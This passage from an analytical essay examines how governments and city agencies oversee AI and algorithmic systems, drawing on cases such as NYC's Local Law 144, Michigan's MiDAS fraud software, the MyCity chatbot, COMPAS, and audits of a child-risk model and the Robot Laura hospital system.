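### Counting laws and policies

Outside experts can also record what each country has put in place, which avoids relying on officials' own accounts. The largest recent effort of this kind is the 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. Its publisher, a South African think tank called the Global Center on AI Governance, summarises the results in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The Center turned international commitments, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, into indicators. It then hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025.

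The average score is about 35 out of 100. Countries in the Global North average 55, those in the Global South 27 and African countries 22.

This edition records separately whether a country has a policy framework and whether anyone has implemented it. The experts found evidence of implementation for 55% of active frameworks worldwide and 45% of those in the Global South. A budget, a consultation or a training programme can count as evidence, so the share of frameworks that constrain anyone's conduct is probably lower. In the Global South, 78% of frameworks are not legally binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

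In Africa, experts found implementation for 66% of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. A plausible reason is that few people oppose a training course, while a rule against biased or intrusive systems requires somebody to stop an existing practice.

Worldwide, the weakest area is governments' own use of AI in public services, such as the welfare software in Telangana and Spain. Only 18% of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. The experts found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries.

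The country scores are a poor guide to oversight capacity, though, because the Center set out to measure commitment to human rights in AI as well as the capacity to deliver on it. A well-staffed state that has made few commitments can therefore score modestly. Nigeria scores 45.9, slightly more than Singapore (45.2) and China (43.6), and the Kyrgyz Republic (51.6) is ahead of South Korea (47.7), but few people would infer that Nigeria's regulators are better placed than Singapore's to inspect a bank's lending model.

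Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* (2026) reports that Nigeria ranks first in Africa and 38th in the world, with credit for its work on AI literacy and children's rights. Nigerian lawyers were less positive in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026). Many doubted that regulators understood the technology well enough to write or enforce rules for it. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one wrote. Others pointed to weak enforcement, and the study adds that agencies often leave existing legal provisions unused because they lack the will, resources or technical knowledge to apply them. A lawyer at a financial technology company said the company relied heavily on AI but had no formal policy on it. Another participant complained that fraud-detection tools flag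 legitimate payments because nobody has adapted them to local habits.

This is weak evidence about regulators. The researchers invited about 400 members of a lawyers' WhatsApp group to fill in an online form, and 27 did. Seven more lawyers took part in a focus group. None of them spoke for a regulator, and all answered in 2024, before the 2025 national strategy that helped Nigeria's ranking. The two accounts can both be right, since a country can make good commitments that its regulators struggle to act on.

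Older measures have similar problems. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) examines the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model, which assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. They hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil-society groups, then grade the country's institutions on a five-stage scale. A country can earn a good grade for public awareness because the government ran a campaign, even if few people saw or understood it. Albayaydh and Flechais draw on experience of conducting these assessments and on earlier fieldwork in Jordan. They argue that a household there can be covered by a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy while a domestic worker doesn't know that the living-room camera is filming her, or where to complain.

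They also cite a comparison of seven leading indexes of countries' AI readiness, which found that the average correlation between them was only 33% to 47%. A country's rank depends a good deal on which index a reader uses. The indexes should agree far more closely if they all measure the same capacity well.

### Isomorphic mimicry and premature load bearing

According to Albayaydh and Flechais, cybersecurity maturity scores influence where donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars. This gives governments a reason to create whatever the assessors count. The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for adopting the outward form of a working institution without its ability to function. The idea comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake gains protection by looking like a venomous one. Even when everyone involved acts in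 good faith, a government can benefit from an agency that looks like a respected foreign regulator, because donors and investors can see that the agency exists more easily than they can see whether it works.

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) discusses an experiment in which economists posted letters to invented addresses in 159 countries, all of which had agreed by treaty to return undeliverable mail. Some countries returned every letter and others returned none, though an index that counted rules would have given all 159 the same score.

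Premature load bearing is the related mistake of giving an institution more demanding work than it can yet handle. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue that the strain can destroy the ability the institution already had. For instance, an overloaded inspectorate might start approving files that nobody has read, and its staff might learn that paperwork is what counts. Mimicry makes this more likely, because a government that copies a foreign law also takes on a workload designed for a foreign administration.

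### Bangladesh and the European model

In January 2026, Bangladesh's interim government published a draft national AI policy for 2026 to 2030. Chowdhury and Das think it could pass for an EU policy. The draft provides for seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems, and an independent oversight committee with court-like powers. Income per person in Bangladesh is about $2,800 a year, and the government's main databases cannot exchange information.

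Naito's condition for real review, V × L ≤ C, gives a sense of the possible load. Suppose, for illustration, that the new data authority's dozen officials had to review the impact assessments. If each official worked 220 days a year and a review took one official ten days, they could complete 264 reviews a year if they did nothing else. Banks, phone companies, hospitals and ministries in a country of more than 170 million people could plausibly produce more assessments than that. Officials who are new to machine learning might also need more than ten days per review, or miss the important problems.

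But Bangladesh has not adopted this policy. DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026) describes a text open for comment. Hasan's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* reports that an earlier draft, from 2024, never became final. In July 2026, a minister in the new government told a conference in Shanghai that the government was still preparing its AI policy (The Financial Express, 2026). Calling the Bangladeshi policy mimicry is therefore a prediction about how its institutions would work if the government created them.

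Ghana and Indonesia have had longer to show results, but neither had set up the AI body its national strategy called for. Mimicry usually produces an agency, though one that doesn't function. Ghana launched its strategy in October 2023, and its cabinet approved it in February 2026, but the planned Responsible AI Office did not exist as of April 2026. The AI ethics council in Indonesia's 2020 strategy did not exist either, although Indonesian authorities had begun using facial recognition in law enforcement without a legal framework for it.

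European law is a common model for AI rules elsewhere. When the Cambridge Centre asked financial authorities which AI frameworks they refer to, 42% named the EU AI Act and 5% named the African Union's AI strategy. The World Bank notes that Peru's rules for AI in public administration approach cybersecurity similarly to the EU's, with regular digital-security audits. Brazil's pending bill would ban manipulative systems, social scoring and real-time biometric identification, all of which the EU act also restricts. Governments also draw on companies' proposals. Chowdhury and Das write that Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy drew on a Google report recommending cloud computing, which Google sells, and that Google committed $2.1 million to the strategy's development.

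The EU itself has struggled to prepare for enforcing its AI Act. Chowdhury and Das count only eight of the 27 member states that had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline. Rost's figures imply a higher number, probably because the two counts use different criteria. The organisations writing the technical standards that companies need to prove that they comply also missed their deadline and were aiming for late 2026. The EU has since postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Companies had lobbied for a delay, so the postponement is not purely a sign of limited capacity.

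Postponing the duties is a reasonable way to avoid premature load bearing, because it gives the authorities and standards bodies time to prepare. But a country that modeled its law on the act and copied the original timetable could have to enforce the duties before the EU does, with fewer staff and without finished standards to refer to.

### Whether to legislate before the capacity exists

Chowdhury and Das think a regulatory framework nobody can enforce is itself harmful. Citizens may believe they have protection when they don't, and investors may count on a regulator that isn't functioning. Chowdhury and Das still don't want developing countries to delay regulation, because unregulated AI is already doing damage there.

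Other observers see the Bangladeshi draft as a useful start. Wasif (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, calls it a genuine attempt to build governance before the technology outpaces oversight, and points to its bans on mass surveillance and social scoring. McGill University's *Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh* treats the change of government as an opportunity because the rules are still at an early stage.

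A law can probably help before a regulator is able to enforce it. A finance ministry is unlikely to fund an office that doesn't legally exist, so the mandate may have to come before the budget. People outside the government can also use a law. Civio, for instance, used transparency law to win access to the BOSCO code. In Kenya, the High Court suspended a national biometric identity scheme over privacy violations and the risk of discrimination, according to Okoro and colleagues. Some regulators with small budgets have also used general data protection laws against large companies, as Kenya's did when it suspended Worldcoin's iris scanning.

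These examples support the case for binding laws that courts can apply, but most AI frameworks in the Global South are not binding. A citizen has little basis for a court case under a strategy that calls for an ethics council.

It is harder to say how often passing a law leads to real oversight capacity. The Global Index is somewhat encouraging. Its experts found signs of implementation for nearly half of the Global South's frameworks, and the frameworks they examined were often only a year or two old. Chowdhury and Das chose four countries to illustrate a problem, so their cases can't show how common failure is. But newness may not explain every failure, since Indonesia has had six years to build capacity.

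Experience in financial supervision suggests that capacity takes years to build. World Bank staff write in the Cambridge Centre's report that, among authorities in emerging and developing economies, those with the most advanced AI tools had generally been experimenting for six to eight years. These supervisors were learning to use AI, and learning to oversee other people's systems may take more or less time. If it takes about as long, an authority that Bangladesh opened in 2027 would become proficient between 2033 and 2035, at least three years after the draft policy's period ends.

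That would be a reason to start soon but to give the new authority few duties. A dozen officials might manage to review the lending models of the largest banks, and could learn from doing it, but they could not supervise every high-risk system in the economy. The Bangladeshi text is still a draft, so the government can reduce the number of bodies and duties in it before it takes effect.

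## Local governments and city agencies as overseers

Rich countries also have public bodies with little capacity to oversee AI, particularly cities, counties and state agencies. They run many services in which bad software can hurt people, including welfare, housing and policing, but many have nobody who can evaluate a model. Even New York City, which has one of the largest and richest local governments in the world, has struggled to oversee AI.

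### Local Law 144

Many employers use software to score or screen job applicants. In July 2023 New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of it. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who must test whether the tool puts some groups at a disadvantage. An employer covered by the law has three duties:

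1. It must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity.
2. It must post a summary of the results on its website.
3. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a very low ratio and still comply with it, though other discrimination laws apply.

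The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, takes this to mean that an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered.

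For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in late 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit (5%) and 12 a notice (4%).

The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided its software falls outside the law, and nobody outside the company can tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also leans towards firms that hire Cornell graduates.

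The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense because the city's maximum fine for one violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost far more.

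In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's enforcement over the law's first two years. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems concerned the audits' quality, data, methods and public posting, and the auditors' independence, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

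If all 17 potential violations are real and include the one DCWP found, the department recognised about 6% of the problems in documents it had already collected, compared with 50% for the weak office in the worked example above. DCWP's true figure may be higher, because the violations were only potential and DCWP has not agreed to investigate them all.

DCWP had found the 32 companies in publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so it was checking employers that had at least posted something. For all other employers it relied on complaints, which is a weak method here because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that software rejected them. The Comptroller's staff also found that 75% of their test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for residents, never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer.

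DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The resource explanation is only partly convincing, because the department had a workbook for conducting these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but used neither. An overworked team may skip such steps, but both were available without a bigger budget. Accounts of the department's powers also differ. *Null Compliance* describes a department with no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could act without a complaint and rarely did.

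DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has reported.

### How American cities buy AI

Cities also have to oversee the AI they use themselves, most of which they buy. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, five of which could not develop their own AI.

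For a large purchase, a city normally publishes its requirements, scores the competing bids and negotiates a contract. Each step gives staff a chance to ask how well the product works. But AI can reach a city in several ways that skip some or all of them:

- An employee buys a cheap subscription with a city purchasing card, because the price is below the threshold for a formal review.
- A company or foundation donates the software. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift".
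- The city joins a contract that another government has already negotiated, and accepts its terms.
- A vendor adds AI features to software that the city already uses.

Price thresholds exempt cheap purchases from the formal purchasing process because officials assume that such purchases carry little risk. That assumption is reasonable for office supplies, but free software can still be risky. One city employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. Their study covered only seven cities and leaned towards large ones, so it doesn't establish a national pattern. Smaller cities may well do worse, since their employees were less likely to know where to get help.

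Even when staff review a product, they may not know what to ask or how to interpret the answer. A privacy manager in a large city said her department asked vendors for their R-squared, a statistic for how closely a model fits data, but could not tell what value was good enough. Another city bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

Vendors also cited intellectual property when they refused to give cities accuracy figures by demographic group or details of the training data. One city that was struggling to reach a vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. Staff in another city devised their own test of whether its gunshot detection system still worked, because the vendor supplied neither results nor a testing method. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which examines early-warning software in education, adds that a contractual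 right to audit a product is often of little use, because the product is too complex or the vendor restricts access.

The experience of an official whom the researchers call Rebecca suggests that authority matters as much as expertise. A vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Because her city required an AI review before any purchase, she was able to turn the product down without needing to understand the model. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

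Johnson and colleagues also cite research that reported gaps in staff knowledge of AI risks and a lack of clear standards among public buyers in Kenya, Uganda and the US federal government. Rich and poor countries therefore face similar kinds of problems, though this research can't show whether the problems are equally severe.

A city that buys AI in many ways can lose track of what it has. New York City had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools as of April 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies report their own tools, and some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary. The city had only partly carried out the improvements that the State Comptroller recommended three years earlier.

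### Michigan's fraud accusations

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes lawsuits alleging that the software relied on crude assumptions. For example, if an employer reported that a worker had quit, the system accepted this even when the employer had laid the worker off. The worker's claim then looked like fraud, because people who quit were ineligible for benefits.

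The agency demanded repayment of the benefits, plus a 400% fine and interest. Someone who had received $3,000 would have owed about $15,000 before interest. A county sheriff's office refused to hire Carmelita Colvin, who had two degrees in criminal justice, because of a false fraud charge and the resulting debt.

The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and gives an error rate of 93%, which comes from a partial audit by the agency. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) gives the same rate but a lower count, just over 20,000 people, which would fit an audit of roughly 22,000 cases. The error rate across all accusations may therefore have been lower than 93%, but both counts are in the tens of thousands, and false accusations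 on that scale are a severe failure.

The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the software's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The state had also laid off many of its staff in favour of automated processing. A caseworker with no training in data science could have checked a case by telephoning the claimant and the employer and asking why the job ended.

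By January 2017 the agency had moved away from the automated system and reassigned its director. Compensation took much longer. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action alleging that it had seized people's property without due process (Michigan Attorney General, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). A judge gave final approval 15 months later. About 3,200 people, around 8% of the 40,000 accused, shared the money, and their lawyer said each would get back more than they had lost. Some of the others may never have paid anything, but Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone who had been wrongly accused was eligible.

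### New York's business chatbot

New York launched its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters from two news outlets, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in early 2024 and found that it recommended breaking the law. One answer drew on relevant information about tips but still stated that employers could take a share of them. Another stated that businesses could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Wilkins gives both examples in *Fight City Hall*. The chatbot also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, according to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*.

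Days after the story broke, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had left the chatbot online. The city did strengthen the warning on the page, telling users to double-check every answer and not treat it as legal advice (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). But a shop owner who could reliably check an answer against the city's rules would have had little need for the chatbot.

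Nearly two years later, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to end the chatbot, mainly to save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, and The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000. At the end of January 2026, the city had no date for taking it down. Vice describes it as discontinued.

The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's digital services on which New York had spent $100 million. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concludes that the city managed the project and its contracts poorly.

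New York City's chatbot is a poor example of a system outmatching its overseer. The city had full authority over the chatbot and could have switched it off. It also had lawyers who knew the rules and press reports that listed specific errors. It is unclear how many business owners acted on the chatbot's bad advice.

### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

COMPAS is a statistical model that uses a defendant's criminal history and demographic information to estimate how likely they are to commit another crime. Some US judges consult its scores when sentencing defendants. Its developer, Equivant, treats the method as a trade secret.

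In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing even though the court could not verify how COMPAS worked. It required that the scores come with written warnings about the model's limitations and that they not determine the sentence.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost uses COMPAS as his example of proprietary opacity, the kind that disclosure can fix. He cites research by Dressel and Farid, who found that the model predicted who would reoffend only marginally better than untrained volunteers did.

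The court's warnings are a limited substitute for inspection. A judge who reads them knows to be careful, but can't tell from them whether a particular score is too high or too low. The news organisation ProPublica studied the model's results and found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. That is strong evidence about the model as a whole, but a defendant can't use it to find a mistake in their own score.

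Rost notes that several jurisdictions have since restricted or withdrawn such tools, so the legal system could act without seeing the method. But no national body monitors their use, and there is no standard way to report errors.

### What each overseer lacked

The table gives a judgment on what was missing in each case. The evidence is better for some entries than for others, particularly on staffing.

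| Case | Skill | Access | Staff | Legal duty or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Probably short, given the problems DCWP missed | Short, because employers could keep audits to themselves | DCWP said so | Weak, since employers judged whether the law covered them |
| Michigan | Enough to check a claim | Enough | Short after layoffs | The right to due process existed, but the agency did not build in a human check |
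| New York chatbot | Enough | Enough | Probably enough to switch it off | Full power, but weak internal checks |
| COMPAS | Available from outside experts | Blocked by trade secrecy | Not the main problem | The court could limit use, but nobody had a duty to monitor the tool |

A lack of technical skill only partly explains these failures. It probably contributed to DCWP's errors, and it clearly affects cities that buy AI. But a caseworker could have caught many of Michigan's mistakes, and reporters caught the chatbot's by typing in questions. These cases are evidence that unsophisticated systems can do serious harm where oversight fails, but weaker evidence that the overseers were unable to do better. National failures in Australia and the Netherlands also raise the question of whether overseers could have done better.

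### Sharing and building expertise

Cities can share some of this expertise. The GovAI Coalition, which began in San José, California, in 2023, now has more than 600 public-sector members, mostly US state and local governments. It publishes a FactSheet with 23 questions for vendors about what their system does, how they built it and how well it performs. It also offers contract language that would require a vendor to fix problems and let the city monitor performance. A small city can copy both at almost no cost.

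Vendors' answers have been less useful than the questions. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets on how much they disclosed. Many were clear about what the product was for, but 21 gave no performance results, and 22 said little or nothing of use about training data. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, which makes it hard for a city to compare products. The coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete, so each member has to judge the answers itself.

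Interviews with vendors help explain this. Many saw the FactSheet as a chance to advertise, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and some worried about giving information to competitors. Kuehnert and colleagues think the form works better as the start of a conversation in which the city follows up on vague answers. That seems right, but the city needs someone who can recognise a vague answer and has time to pursue it. So far, the coalition's members have shared the work of writing questions more than the work of evaluating products. Some of the employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed also wanted help with evaluation, such as a certification scheme that would vet products for them.

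New York has also shown that a city can add capacity quickly when it pays for it. During 2026 the mayor gave DCWP more money and staff, and the department gained a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm tells clients to expect closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and to list the automated hiring tools they use. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers. That case was about pay, where the department has long experience of enforcement, so it is only indirect evidence that DCWP will get better at checking bias audits.

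The city has moved more slowly on its own AI. A law passed in 2025 requires it to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. In August, City Hall said the budget included six posts for the office, according to Route Fifty, but the city had announced nothing further about its work.

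## What independent audits found in systems already in use

Most of the failures described so far were discovered through complaints, reporting or lawsuits, which usually start after someone has been harmed. An independent audit examines the system directly, so it can find faults that nobody has complained about. If premises 1 and 4 are right, audits of ordinary software under weak overseers should find serious faults that the people in charge had missed.

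### How few audits there are

Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, mostly in welfare, health, education, justice and policing. About 60% date from the past four years, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The researchers who compiled the list often couldn't find out which agency ran an algorithm or whether it was still in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments across all the regions they surveyed.

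The two figures cover different regions, and the second treats a series of similar assessments as one item. GobLab, a research group at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, has assessed thirteen systems in Africa and Asia. Counting these separately would bring the total above thirty. For Latin America alone, Galdon Clavell and Magaard list five full audits, about 2% of 234. Adding the Chilean assessments would raise the share to roughly 7%.

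Two of those five audits remain unpublished. In a third, a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires studied software that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta. The laboratory worked from the published description of the method and still found contamination in the training data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. The three academic audits from India tested commercial face and speech recognition systems, which did well on Western benchmarks but much worse on Indian faces and voices. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a system in use in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

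Few institutions have the job of changing this. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, with less than 0.5% of it, roughly $21 million, for oversight and governance. The AI safety institutes governments have recently founded test frontier models, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the institutes' mandates don't include monitoring systems already in use. These examples support the second half of premise 4, at least as a description of where official attention has gone.

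### A model that scores 3.9 million children

In 2019 and 2020 Eticas audited a national system for finding children whose rights are at risk. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit, which gave Eticas unusually broad access to the data. Because of a confidentiality agreement, Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't name the institution or the country, which is in southern South America.

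The data cover 3.9 million children. Every month the software estimates risk from 280 variables, drawn from seven official sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's files. It suggests an alert for children in the top 5% of estimated risk. Local childhood offices in pilot municipalities use the resulting lists to decide which children to look into first.

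The developers had no official record of whether a child's rights were at risk, so they needed a substitute that the model could learn to predict. They tried five and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. The audit found that they chose it because the model predicted it most accurately, rather than because it most closely matched a violation of rights. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, because it has no room, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore gives higher scores to children who resemble the agency's past cases. A child in a district the agency rarely reaches could be in great danger and still get a low score.

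The system's headline figure was an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.94, which measures how well the model ranks people. Given one child whom the state had separated from their family and one whom it had not, the model would score the first child higher about 94% of the time. At the threshold for alerts, it detected 73% of the children whom the state did separate, but a caseworker could easily take the AUC to mean that the model is right for 94% of children.

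The AUC does not depend on how common separation is, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right that it was inflated because only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated. The same model would also score 0.94 if half of all children were separated, and over 90% of its alerts would then be correct. At the actual rate, most of its alerts are wrong.

The table below gives a rough estimate of how many. It applies the audit's rates to all 3.9 million children and assumes that the 73% holds when the system flags the top 5% nationwide. The estimate is not from the audit. The pilot municipalities would have seen far fewer alerts.

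| | Separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,541 | 186,459 | 195,000 |
| Not flagged | 3,159 | 3,701,841 | 3,705,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 3,888,300 | 3,900,000 |

About 4% of the flagged children are true cases. The rest are false alarms by the model's own standard, though some may need help that doesn't involve separation. Overall accuracy would be no better a guide than the AUC, since a model that flagged nobody would classify 99.7% of children correctly, compared with 95% for this one.

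The model is still far better than chance. Flagging 5% of children at random would catch only 5% of the cases, and a child the model flags is about fifteen times as likely as the average child to be a case. An alert that is right one time in 23 may justify a call to the child's school, but it is poor grounds for treating a parent as a suspect. The number of alerts is also a problem. If a caseworker needed two hours to look into each one, a single national list would take about 220 person-years.

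The 27% that the model missed is hard to interpret, since the auditors could count children as missed only if the state had found them and separated them from their families. Caseworkers who trust the 0.94 may stop looking into children without an alert. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn of this but have no figures on how often it has happened.

The model also scored some groups higher than others:

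- It rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identity number, so they probably appear less often in the records.
- Indigenous children scored higher than other children, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Other variables presumably carried the same information. Leaving it out mainly made the difference harder to monitor.
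- Children with a relative who had been through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction.
- Scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the model worked in practice as a detector of poverty.

Poor children may score higher because they face more danger or because the agency watches poor families more closely. The scores alone don't show which, so a higher score is not necessarily an error. The auditors recommended checking how well the model works for each group, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

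The clearest fault is that the system scores 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information about their parents, every month, although the developers left both groups out of training and testing. Nobody knows how accurate those scores are. The model also gave heavy weight to some circumstances that were very rare in its training data. For example, the records showed maternal substance abuse for only 0.3% of children, which left very few cases to learn from.

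Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. Its recommendations included telling caseworkers the detection rate and explaining what the model really predicts. The institutions that commissioned the report never released it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard first described the findings in 2026. They assume that the system is still running and can't tell whether anyone followed the recommendations. Premise 1 concerns errors that somebody notices and corrects, but this audit is evidence only that somebody noticed them.

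### Robot Laura

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to get worse. By 2021 it had analysed more than 8.6 million visits at 40 clinics and hospitals. Eticas audited it that year. The full report, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021), is public.

The software uses five sets of vital signs collected over 24 hours, along with the patient's age, sex, room, ward and length of stay, to estimate the risk of death in hospital. It does this with gradient boosting, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees. Staff at each hospital choose the score that triggers an alert, and the hospital in the audit used 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditors called this cut-off arbitrary because it depended more on how many alerts the team could respond to than on any extreme risk of death.

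The company supplied 2,874 patient records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. The auditors excluded seven minors because there were too few to analyse. The last column of the table is calculated from the audit's counts.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Deaths missed | Alerts | Alerts before a death | Survivors with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 7.3% |
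| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 8.3% |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 2 | 102 | 58 (57%) | 13.1% |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 4 | 114 | 48 (42%) | 11.9% |
| Men 60+ | 807 | 155 | 9 | 290 | 146 (50%) | 22.1% |
| Women 60+ | 698 | 122 | 6 | 256 | 116 (45%) | 24.3% |

The system flagged 818 patients, of whom 398 died, and missed 23 deaths. It predicted death for 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, but 17.4% of men and about 12% of women died. Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer deaths is sensible if a false alarm leads only to a nurse's visit. Some patients counted as false alarms may also have survived because staff responded to the alert.

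The audit's main finding is that Laura predicts less well for women aged 18 to 39, and it advises hospitals to warn staff that the system underestimates these women's risk. The table gives only weak support for this. Laura missed one death among 12 in that group and one among 20 for men of the same age, so a single patient could reverse the comparison. The groups differ more in the share of alerts that came before a death, which was 39% for the women and 68% for the men. The audit treats this as a sign that the system underestimates young women's risk, but a low share means too many alarms, which suggests that the system overestimates it.

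Most of this difference arises because fewer of the young women died, which the audit mentions as one possible explanation. Among survivors, the system raised alarms at nearly the same rate for both sexes. The results for ages 40 to 59 are a slightly better reason for concern, since the system missed 4 of 52 deaths among women and 2 of 60 among men, but these numbers are also very small. Laura has processed millions of visits, so the company and its hospitals probably have enough data to settle the question.

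Other findings are more certain. The scores were least reliable in the middle of the range, where men and women also differed most. The auditors recommended recalibrating the model around the cut-off. Hospital screens listed patients by code but showed their bed numbers alongside, which made them easy to identify. The company had also told staff too little about how accuracy varied between groups.

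Researchers have compared Laura with earlier practice, which is rare for the systems in this group. The audit cites a study of about 121,000 hospital visits in which the best machine-learning model reached an AUC of 0.961, compared with 0.697 for a standard early-warning score. But better predictions didn't clearly lead to better care. Another study compared 60 patients' records from before and after one hospital installed Laura. The average time to attend to patients fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but the time to prescribe antibiotics did not change significantly.

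Laura is therefore a partial counterexample to premise 4. It is a fairly simple model that ran for about five years before Eticas audited it, and it seems to have worked reasonably well in the one hospital that Eticas checked. Its setting probably helped, because a nurse can test an alert within minutes by examining the patient, while a childhood office may wait years to learn whether a score was right.

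### Facial recognition in Buenos Aires

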